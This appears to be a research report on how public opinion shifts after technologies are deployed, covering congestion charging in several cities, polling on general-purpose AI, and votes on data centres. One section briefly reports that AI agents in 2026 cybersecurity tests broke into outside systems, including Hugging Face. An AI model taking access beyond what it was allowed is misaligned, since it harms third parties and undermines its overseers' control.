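Some people seem to have known in 2006 that they had become more positive about the charge, and later forgotten. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents were yes-voters who said they had become more positive that year. When researchers asked again about 2006 in December 2007, only 13% said they had.

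The second answer can't be right. Counting the undecided, the share intending to vote yes rose by 19 points between 2005 and 2006, so at least 19% of people must have become more positive. Eliasson concludes that more than half of those who did so did not report it later. The exact share is uncertain because the surveys questioned new people each time and the 2007 sample came from the city alone. But the two areas differed so little that the change of area can hardly account for the gap. Members of a Dutch panel questioned before and after Chernobyl were similarly poor at describing how their own views had changed.

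Drivers were also unaware of how much their behaviour had changed. Just before the trial, 16% of car owners said they would cross the ring less often, and during it 24% said they did. Eliasson estimates that these answers add up to a fall of 5% to 10% in private car trips, but the actual fall was around 30%, so drivers had not noticed about three-quarters of the reduction. An ordinary traffic model, using only travel times and costs, had predicted a 16% fall in total traffic during charging hours, and the actual fall was 20%.

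### Gothenburg: the gain did not last

*Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2017) reports that support has risen after charging began in virtually every city that tried it, including London, Milan and Singapore. This excludes cities such as Edinburgh and Manchester, where opposition stopped the charge before anyone could get used to it. Lyon introduced a charge in 1997 and soon dropped it because the public disliked it.

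Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced its congestion charge in January 2013. Its politicians mainly wanted revenue for a package of transport projects, the largest of which was a rail tunnel called the West Link. Hess and Börjesson compared random samples from November 2012 and November 2013. Excluding the undecided, the share who would vote for the charge and the package rose from 33% to 50%. In response to a different question just before the charge began, 27% said they felt positive towards it.

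Gothenburg had so far resembled Stockholm, but in September 2014, 55% of its voters chose to abolish the charge. The vote was advisory, and politicians kept the charge and raised the rush-hour price by 22% the following January. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that a poll just after the referendum showed 51% support. The poll may have differed from the vote because many of the 22% who were undecided had voted no, or because supporters were more willing to answer. By March 2016 support was declining again, whereas in Stockholm it had passed 70% by 2013.

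Several factors could explain the difference. Gothenburg's queues were mostly around one motorway junction, so there was less to gain, and traffic fell by 12%. More people there depend on their cars, including many on low incomes. The West Link was unpopular and, by one estimate, worth less than half its cost. Börjesson and Kristoffersson think that spending the revenue on something visible, which planners usually recommend to win people over, can backfire if people consider the project a waste.

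*An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Congestion Charges on Public Opinion*, which relies mostly on panel data from Gothenburg car owners, adds that the more people paid, the less they liked the charge, though their opinion depended more on whether they thought it was fair and expected it to work.

### Bergen: less congestion, same opinion

Bergen, in Norway, put a ring of toll booths around its centre in 1986. 13% of residents were in favour and 54% were against, but a year later 50% were in favour. The toll was a flat fee to pay for roads. On 1 February 2016 the city turned it into a congestion charge by raising the price from 25 to 45 kroner (about €4.50) during rush hour and cutting it to 19 kroner at other times.

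*Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* describes five telephone surveys, two before the prices changed and three after, each of at least 600 people. Interviewers asked how positive or negative people were about the new prices, on a scale from 1 to 7. Drivers spent over 7,000 fewer hours a day in queues after the change, yet average support was 3.85 before and 3.78 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

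Opinion did change in some parts of the city. Among the areas with main roads to the centre, the north had the largest cut in delays and the largest rise in support, while the west had the smallest cut and a fall in support. This pattern would be expected if people judge a charge by its effect on their own journeys, but it rests on a handful of areas. The rise in the north could easily be chance, and the fall in the west is only borderline statistically significant. The clearest change was in Arna, a small eastern borough with no direct road to the centre, where support apparently also fell, though only about 100 people there took part.

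The researchers suspect that thirty years of arguing about tolls had left most Bergen residents with fixed opinions, unlike Stockholm's voters, who were judging something new. The new prices also provoked street protests by a movement called "Enough is enough!"

### New York: the answer depends on the question

On 5 January 2025, New York began charging most cars up to $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The plan had been considered on and off since about 2007 (Murn, 2026, *New York City's congestion pricing one year later*). Support fell as the start date approached, as it had in Stockholm. In January 2019, 52% of people across the state supported the charge, according to Streetsblog. In June 2024, when Governor Kathy Hochul postponed it, voters were nearly twice as likely to back the delay as to oppose it (Brachfeld, 2024, *Congestion pricing*).

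The next table follows the polls by Siena College, in New York State and in the city.

| Siena poll | State: for | State: against | City: for | City: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 29% | 51% | 32% | 56% |
| March 2025 | 33% | 40% | 42% | 35% |
| May 2025 | 39% | 41% | – | – |
| June 2025 | 37% | 44% | – | – |

The city figures that supporters have emphasized, reported in Streetsblog's *Siena poll support for congestion pricing keeps rising* (2025), come from two differently worded Siena questions. In December, Siena asked whether people supported the charge. In March, according to NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls city voters approve* (2025), it asked whether the charge should remain, as Governor Hochul wanted, or go, as President Trump wanted. Most of the city's voters are Democrats, so naming Trump as the opponent probably added support. 23% of city voters were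 in the middle or unsure.

A Quinnipiac poll that month asked a plain question and got a different result, with 41% in support and 54% opposed (Streetsblog's *Thursday's Headlines*, 2025). These figures, from two months after charging began, were almost the same as the 42% and 52% in Quinnipiac's 2018 poll of city voters (Streetsblog's *New Yorkers' Opinion of Congestion Pricing*, 2018). By contrast, about six in ten city voters wanted the charge to continue in an early 2025 poll that was welcomed by a business group in favour of the charge (1010 WINS's *6 in 10 NYC voters want congestion pricing to continue*).

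In June, Siena College (2025) found that slightly more voters statewide wanted to end the charge than keep it, though more city voters still wanted to keep it than end it. People upstate seldom drive into Manhattan, and the suburban drivers who do opposed the charge.

The charge has done roughly what its planners wanted. *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, by the MTA, which runs the charge, reports 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year, a fall of 11%. The charge was still running in September 2026. The latest figure on opinion comes from *Congestion Pricing*, a review of the first year by Acadia Center, an environmental advocacy group. It reports that 57% of city residents want the charge to continue, citing "a recent poll" without naming the pollster. That is much higher than the 42% in March 2025, but a question about continuing a policy usually gets more favorable answers than one about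 supporting it. It would therefore be wise to wait for Siena or Quinnipiac to repeat an old question before concluding that opinion in New York has changed as it did in Stockholm.

### Fairness, money, trust and the environment

Hess and Börjesson also studied the attitudes behind people's opinions, in Stockholm, Gothenburg, Helsinki and Lyon. Two of the cities had no charge, one had an established charge, and they surveyed one just before and after its charge began. Each survey had between 1,178 and 1,837 respondents. Besides the voting question, they asked people whether they agreed with statements on other subjects, such as that taxes are too high or that motor traffic threatens nature. They then grouped the answers into four general attitudes and estimated how each related to the vote.

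| | Stockholm | Gothenburg | Helsinki | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the environment | More support | More support | More support | More support |
| Accepts taxes | More support | More support | More support | More support |
| Accepts higher prices for scarce things | More support | More support | More support | No clear effect |
| Wants more equality | Less support | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less support |
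| Expects to pay often | Less support | Less support | Less support | Less support |

Concern about fairness between rich and poor therefore matters less than the public debate suggests. Some people may bring up the poor because it sounds better than complaining about their own bill. These surveys did not cover fairness between districts, which seems to matter in Bergen.

They did not measure trust in government directly either. The closest evidence is an earlier study of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, which Eliasson summarises. It found that people who doubted that a public authority could distribute something scarce fairly were more hostile to the charge, as were people who disliked speed cameras.

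In Gothenburg these attitudes barely changed in the year the charge began, and they were about as closely tied to the vote afterwards as before. The general level of support did change, as in Stockholm.

### What the order of events achieved

Stockholm's voters were better placed to judge the charge than people answering an early poll. They had spent seven months paying it or watching their neighbours pay, then several weeks without it as traffic returned. The city had also published its measurements well before the vote.

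The voters' answer also counted because all the parties had promised to respect it. The separate ballot let people judge the charge apart from the politicians who had imposed it. On the day the charge won, the centre-right alliance, which had campaigned against it, increased its share of the vote from 48% to 54%. The alliance took office and brought the charge back.

The hardest part to justify is starting the trial, which in Stockholm went against the wishes of about two-thirds of the public and broke an election promise. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to do this on the ground that voters will be glad later, and worries that planners could use the argument to justify anything. A vote that can end the policy is a reasonable safeguard, but whoever sets the date has a great deal of influence over the result. The people of Stockholm would have rejected in 2005 the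 charge they approved in 2006. It isn't obvious that the second answer deserves more respect just because it came later, and the best reason for preferring it is that by then they knew what they were voting on.

To be a safeguard, the vote must also be able to end the charge. Gothenburg's residents voted after twenty months of charging, longer than Stockholm's had experienced, but they could not end the charge by voting against it. A city can offer such a vote only on something it can stop. Stockholm could switch off its cameras, but that would have wasted much of the roughly €200 million spent on the system and its first year. The risk of such a loss is presumably why few governments run trials on this scale.

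## General-purpose AI: more use and more concern

General-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can answer questions, write text or computer code and do many other tasks, came without the kind of trial and vote that Stockholm held on its congestion charge. It does have something like a launch date, 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with an internet connection could try. By September 2026 the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Polls from before the release measured acceptability, since very few respondents had ever used such a system. Some pollsters have since repeated their questions.

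### What the early surveys asked

Early surveys mostly found mild approval. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans about the development of AI, and 41% supported it, 22% opposed it and 28% took neither side. From 2020 to 2022 Jason Jones and Steven Skiena asked Americans every week to rate their support from 1 to 7. The average stayed at or above the midpoint of 4 for all 82 weeks, and in April 2022 it was 4.48.

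Jones (2025), in *Americans' Support for AI Development*, asked a similar question after the release of ChatGPT. Every day from April to November 2024, he asked 11 people whether they agreed that they supported further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 1.16 over the last 30, or about 5.0 and 5.2 on the older scale. Jones considers this close to the earlier results. If anything, support was higher, but people tend to agree with survey statements, and his respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they were probably keener on computers than average.

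Early polls predicted fairly well whether Americans would later support AI development, but they asked about an AI quite unlike the one people got. Pew's November 2021 question, reprinted in Pew Research Center (2026), described AI as programs that learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. In 2018 and 2020, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues asked about self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery, weapons and cyber defence (*Adopting AI*, 2023). None of these wordings would have made respondents think of a chatbot that writes a teenager's homework, or of the data centre that runs it.

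The early surveys better anticipated later concerns when they asked people for reasons. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that job loss was already one of the main reasons for concern in 2021, and it has remained one.

### Concern rose before most people had used a chatbot

Pew's main question is whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

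| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey began 12 days after the release of ChatGPT, and concern had barely moved. Nearly all of the 15-point rise came between then and August 2023, after which concern stayed almost the same for three years. A forecast based on the December survey would have been badly wrong by the next summer.

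Few of the people who became concerned about AI in 2023 can have done so because of a bad experience with a chatbot. Only 33% of Americans used chatbots even a year later, according to Pew figures in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Most of the newly concerned were therefore probably reacting to what they read and heard. Their view of whether the technology was acceptable had changed while they still had little or no experience of it.

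Use has grown quickly since then. The share of Americans who use chatbots reached 49% in 2026, and about a quarter of them rely on chatbots daily. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share who never use AI fell from 51% to 38% in everyday life and from 58% to 45% at work. Pew's concern figure stayed level throughout.

Answers to other questions have changed less steadily. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Until that rise, Gallup's results suggested that people were getting used to AI, as San Franciscans did to robotaxis. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had also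 been improving, but it slipped from 31% to 27% in 2026.

### Young adults

Pew's total has stayed level since 2023, but age groups have shifted sharply in opposite directions. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
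| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasise the rise, and the fall has had much less attention. Some of the fall comes from people in their late forties, who were less concerned, moving into the older group. But after three years they would make up only about a fifth of that group, which accounts for roughly two of the 12 points.

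Gallup found the same change among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Expected job losses are the obvious explanation for the growing concern about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share of all adults rose from 64% to 71%. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, the share rose in a single year from 62% to 75% among under-30s and from 73% to 79% among all adults.

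However, people aged 30 to 49 are more worried about their own jobs than young adults are. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 29% of under-30s (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Young adults stand out more on other subjects. In the centre's summer survey, 67% of under-30s expected AI to be bad for the environment and 51% expected it to be bad for education, compared with 35% and 29% of people over 65. So the rise in concern among the young probably has several causes, and a better job market might not reverse it.

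### Users and non-users

The Annenberg surveys are a panel, which is rare in this field. Interviewers questioned the same 1,241 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. They asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative, and the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64. That is between the Dutch students' figures for carbon capture and nuclear power, so views of AI are apparently more settled than views of a technology people have never seen, but less settled than views of one that has been around for decades.

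People who use AI more are less pessimistic about what it will do to the country, but on several specific subjects there is no difference. The table groups respondents to the June and July survey by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| | Never used it | Once to a few times | Many times or almost daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative impact on the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
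| Expect a negative impact on education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

This makes sense if experience teaches people mainly what the tool can do for them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day learns whether it explains algebra well, but not what a company does with the conversations or how many clerks it will employ in 2035. Similarly, robotaxi riders trusted the cars more but were just as likely to want manual control.

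The gap between the views of non-users and heavy users may have widened during 2026. In the first survey, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. That 12-point gap had grown to 25 points by the summer. But the surveys included only about 200 non-users the first time and 250 the second, so the change could be due to chance. The groups also did not contain the same people, because the researchers sorted respondents again in each survey, and the share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The share of non-users who were unsure about AI's impact fell from 23% to 15%.

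Selection is a problem here too, since people who already liked AI are more likely to use it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the gap between users and non-users remains after controlling for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. The listed controls do not include earlier enthusiasm for AI. Following people who took up AI between the two surveys would be a better test, but the topline report does not do this.

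Age groups that use AI more are also not always more optimistic about it. In the summer survey, 37% of under-30s used AI many times a month or more, compared with 21% of people over 65. Yet 47% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of people over 65.

About 35% of light and heavy users together expect AI to harm the country, 19 points lower than the share among non-users. Even if use caused this whole gap, the 16-point rise in chatbot use over two years would have lowered national pessimism by only about three points (16% of 19). One bad month of news could cancel a drop that small. The flat national trend is therefore weak evidence about whether using AI makes people like it more.

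Use has not clearly made people feel better informed, either. Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. But Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount went from 47% in April 2025 to 45% in March 2026.

### Trust and contempt

Before ChatGPT existed, Horowitz and colleagues looked for effects of familiarity by surveying 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for each of the four uses of AI from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive).

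| Average support | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Support was fairly stable, falling slightly for everything except vehicles. To measure familiarity in 2020, the researchers scored people from 0 to 5 based on whether they used AI at home or work, whether they thought services like Netflix used algorithms, and whether they could answer two factual questions. Moving from a low to a high score was associated with a 9% increase in support for self-driving vehicles, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence, but there was no significant effect for weapons.

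Use accounted for most of this, and knowledge for very little. People who answered the factual questions correctly were no more supportive, although Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the questions were too hard. The Annenberg researchers reached a similar result six years later. When they considered use together with how much people had heard about AI, only use was associated with a less negative view.

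The paper's title also mentions contempt, the idea that people who are used to doing a task themselves resist handing it to a machine. The evidence for this is weaker. Respondents with a driving licence supported self-driving vehicles less than the 123 without one, with averages of 2.37 and 2.52, but that difference could be due to chance. Support for the vehicles was about 20% lower in the ten states with the most car manufacturing, though with a wide margin of error. People in the ten states with the most healthcare jobs were more supportive of robotic surgery, the opposite of what the theory might have suggested.

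The better-supported finding is that people approved of a technology for society more readily than for themselves. For vehicles in 2020, average support was 2.41 and average willingness to ride in one was 2.19. The gap was larger for surgery. In 2026, people's objections are likewise strongest where AI affects their own lives, such as their privacy, their children's safety online or a nearby building site. The early study's results fit the pattern of later attitudes quite well, although its questions covered none of the products people went on to use.

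Opposition to autonomous weapons, which many people regard as a moral matter, also depended on circumstances. Average support in 2020 was 2.03 in general and 2.31 for a mission highly important to national security. Some respondents evidently thought that the stakes could outweigh their objection.

### Better performance, same objection

If Friis and Riley's result about an imagined, better AI holds outside a questionnaire, attitudes should soften as AI improves.

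Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, Americans became less likely to say that AI performs worse than people at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) and giving medical advice (down five). Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does about as well as a person, and few think it does better. The share who thought AI did more harm than good barely changed over the same period, from 40% to 39%.

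One reason may be that perceptions of AI's performance have changed only a little so far. Americans as a whole still think AI does worse than people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years. Friis and Riley asked about an AI that was clearly better than people, and most of the public does not believe it has encountered one. Opinion of AI's performance on hiring recommendations has not improved.

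Another reason is that better AI does not reassure people who fear for their jobs, just as better robotaxis do not reassure taxi drivers. Many of the 79% of Americans who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs may be happy to hand over any particular occupation, since they see the overall job loss only when they add all the occupations up. A poll that covers one job at a time can't detect this.

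Nobody appears to have asked the public Friis and Riley's questions again since 2025, so it is unknown whether people still want to keep the same occupations for humans.

### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation*, by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The company disclosed these cases between 30 July and 9 September. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* describes a surge of public attention.

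Pollsters published many polls that month, but hardly any had asked the same question shortly before. The closest comparison is between polls on whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers February, and YouGov (2026) covers May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September.

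| Poll | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 8% |

These figures did not visibly change after the incidents. The polls differ in wording and method, so they could hide a shift of a few points, but probably not a large one. One possible explanation is that concern had little room to rise, because about two-thirds of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast.

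Opinion may have changed on narrower subjects. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after the same warnings. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

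An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, which is more or less what had just happened (NewsRadio WFLA's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026)). It also found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, compared with 39% who expected a negative impact in Annenberg's survey three months earlier. The 57% can't be read as a reaction to the break-ins, because the October question seems to have made people choose a side. Annenberg let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 35% did. Pew and Gallup also found 39% or 40% on the negative side in 2026 when they asked about AI's effect on society, and Gallup's question had a middle answer too, which 52% chose.

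Politics may have had more effect than the incidents. In Jones's daily surveys of 2024, Democrats and Republicans supported AI development about equally. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. These two polls came from different pollsters, but YouGov's own polling over a longer period also suggests a growing divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Support for the childhood vaccine requirement also split along party lines long after vaccines had arrived.

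Pew finished asking its concern question on 28 June 2026, and Annenberg finished its second round on 19 July, both before Anthropic's disclosures. Repeating either survey would allow a before-and-after comparison that could show whether the break-ins changed people's minds. Annenberg could also identify whose minds had changed.

### The votes on data centres

People can like chatbots and still oppose the data centres that run them. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. At least one in eight panel members switched from not opposing a local data centre to opposing one. Views of AI's impact on the country barely changed over the same period.

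Opposition to data centres rose most among the groups that had been least opposed. It went from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 41% to 57% among people over 65. How much people used AI in the first survey did not predict whether they opposed data centres in the second. By the second survey, there had been protests in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Many respondents may have been considering the question seriously for the first time.

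In October, 66% of Americans in the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll also opposed building new data centres. Common Dreams reports a poll by Embold Research for Heatmap Pro in which 75% of respondents opposed AI data centres in their area, including 61% who strongly opposed them.

On 3 November 2026, some of these people could vote on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict them in ten states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These are mostly objections to performance, so a data centre that paid for its own power and used little water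 might have done better.

The polls correctly predicted the direction of the town votes, unlike the 2005 polls in Stockholm before the 2006 referendum. But Stockholm's voters had already lived with the congestion charge, while many of the towns were voting on a data centre that had not been built. Those towns' votes therefore measure acceptability, as the polls do, and might go differently after residents had lived near a finished data centre for five years without trouble.

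The towns were not typical of the country either. A measure reaches the ballot only where a data centre is proposed or feared and enough residents have organised against it. Near-unanimous results in 41 such places are consistent with a national majority of either 61% or 75%.

Yet more people use AI every year. Most heavy users oppose a data centre near their home, so many people must be both adding to the demand for data centres and voting against them. They can be sincere in both. Giving up a chatbot would be a daily inconvenience and do almost nothing to stop a data centre, whereas voting takes little effort and can stop one. Anyone who judged public acceptance by user numbers would have been surprised by the November results.

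## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

After deployment, opinion became more favourable in four of the seven cases and less favourable in the other three. The table gives one pair of figures for each case. Where possible, both come from the same question, asked in a place where the technology was in use by the later date.

| Case | Early measure | Later measure | Change (points) | Do people's early answers predict their own later ones? | Main limit of the evidence |
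|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charging | 34% in Stockholm county would vote yes, 2005 | 68% in its urban core, 2011 | +34 | Unknown | The area polled changed |
| Self-driving cars | 44% of San Francisco voters support robotaxis, 2023 | 67%, 2025 | +23 | Unknown | The cars had arrived before the first poll |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 85% of a British panel likely to take one, 2020 | 97% had a dose, 2021 | +12 | Yes (phi 0.36, maximum 0.44) | Compares an intention with an action |
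| IVF | 77% of Australians approve, 1981 | 86%, 2000–01 | +9 | Unknown | Younger people replaced older ones in the meantime |
| Police facial recognition | 84% of Londoners support live use against violent criminals, 2024–25 | 77%, 2025–26 | −7 | Unknown | The polls are a year apart and their wording favours support |
| General-purpose AI | 63% of Americans not mainly concerned, 2021 | 48%, 2026 | −15 | Partly (correlation 0.64 over four months, on a related question) | Asks about feelings, not approval |
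| Nuclear power | 61% of Americans want more plants, 1976 | 33%, 2011 | −28 | Yes, in a Swiss panel around Fukushima | Dozens of reactors were running before the first poll |

The vaccine case is the only one in which researchers questioned the same people before and after deployment. The Swiss nuclear panel began decades after the first reactors, and the AI panel covers a few months of 2026.

Several of the changes depend heavily on the choice of dates and places. The nuclear figure would be −42 if the series stopped in May 1986, and −2 if it ended with Pew's similar question in 2025. American polls would put IVF at +22, though the question changed. For self-driving cars, Gallup's national question about owning or leasing one would show no change. Another reasonable choice of rows would give a different average, but the changes would still vary a lot.

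### Starting from 40%

A ten-point rise in public support from 85% differs from one from 45%, because far fewer people are left to win over. The simplest forecast for a new technology ignores this difference. It takes the support before the technology arrives, say 40%, and adds the change from one of the seven cases.

Comparing odds, the share in favour divided by the share not in favour, avoids this problem. In Stockholm the odds rose from 34/66, or 0.52, to 68/32, or 2.13, a factor of about 4.1. The same factor would raise the odds for a technology with 40% support from 40/60, or 0.67, to 2.75, which is 73% support. The next table shows both calculations for every case.

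| If opinion changes as it did for | Adding the points | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion charging | 74% | 73% |
| Self-driving cars | 63% | 63% |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 52% | 79% |
| IVF | 49% | 55% |
| Police facial recognition | 33% | 30% |
| General-purpose AI | 25% | 27% |
| Nuclear power | 12% | 17% |

The forecasts run from 12% to 79%. Three of the seven cases lead to a majority by the first method and four by the second, so the cases don't settle whether most people would end up in favour. The average change of +4 points would also have been a poor forecast for the seven cases themselves, with errors of 5 to 32 points.

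These are not probabilities, because the seven cases are not a random sample of all technologies. To narrow the range, a forecaster would need to know why opinion rose in some cases and fell in others.

### Familiarity

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc gave a precise form to the old idea that people come to like whatever they keep encountering. He proposed that repeatedly perceiving something is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it, even if they get nothing out of it. He begins with a newspaper story about a student in Oregon who attended a class for two months inside a large black bag. The other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly.

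Much of Zajonc's evidence is about words. He asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, and in 126 pairs most of them chose the word that was more common in print. This doesn't show that frequency causes liking, since people may write more about good things. So he also relied on experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. In later experiments, liking often rose with repetition and then fell.

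Robotaxis in San Francisco fit the familiarity explanation, since residents pass them every day. Chatbots fit it badly, because the share of Americans who use them rose from a third to a half in two years while concern about AI stayed level. Neither case is mere exposure in Zajonc's sense, because a robotaxi can take someone home or block their street, and a chatbot can help with homework or threaten a job. Zajonc raised the same objection to studies of contact between racial groups, which mixed exposure with cooperation and other factors. Familiarity alone may explain a small improvement in opinion of something that has no consequences, but most technologies pollsters ask about have consequences.

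### Accepting what is already in force

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, thinks opinion can improve as soon as a policy takes effect, before anyone has had time to get used to it. People who feel stuck with something look for reasons to think it isn't so bad, and they feel more stuck once it is real. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies that tested this. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes their design, and Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes.

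In 2014 San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook and asked 29 of them about the ban just before it began and another 50 in the week after. The later group was more positive.

The study of a 2015 smoking ban in Ontario measured memory instead of approval. Smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in places where the law was about to forbid it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Laurin then asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 others two days after it began. Those asked after the ban remembered smoking less in those places than they had first reported, while those asked before it gave about the same answer as before. Laurin interprets this as smokers playing down how much the ban would restrict them.

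The largest study surveyed the same 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after Donald Trump's first inauguration. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people became more positive about Trump as became more negative. Even people who had wanted another candidate, or who thought he had performed badly on the day, tended to think better of him.

The studies give the idea only limited support. The bottle study is tiny, and its two groups may have differed from the start. The inauguration study tracked the same people over time and followed Laurin's preregistered plan, but it had no comparison group because the whole country experienced the inauguration at the same time. All three studies cover only days or weeks, and none is about a technology.

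Laurin concludes that polls taken before any new initiative takes effect will overestimate the opposition to it afterwards. That prediction would have been right for four of the seven cases. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, applies the idea to New York's congestion charge and notes that the effect varies with the issue. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, whereas the Supreme Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

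Newer evidence also suggests that an existing rule attracts support. In *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, Hamrak and Simonovits (2026) asked 2,016 Americans whether 13 real drugs should be legal. They also asked about invented drugs with randomly assigned harms and effects, to estimate support for legalizing an unnamed drug with the same properties as, say, alcohol. Support for legal status was 24 to 62 points higher for alcohol, tobacco and aspirin than for their unnamed equivalents, and 8 to 19 points lower for five illegal drugs, including heroin and LSD.

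People also associate the names of real drugs with parties, relatives and news stories, so the law can't account for the whole gap. Hamrak and Simonovits think the law works partly by shaping what people hear, because someone who has never met a user of an illegal drug learns about the drug mainly from reports of crime and abuse. When they told another sample how experts rated the harms, the gap shrank by about a third for alcohol and tobacco and by less than a fifth for cocaine, LSD and MDMA.

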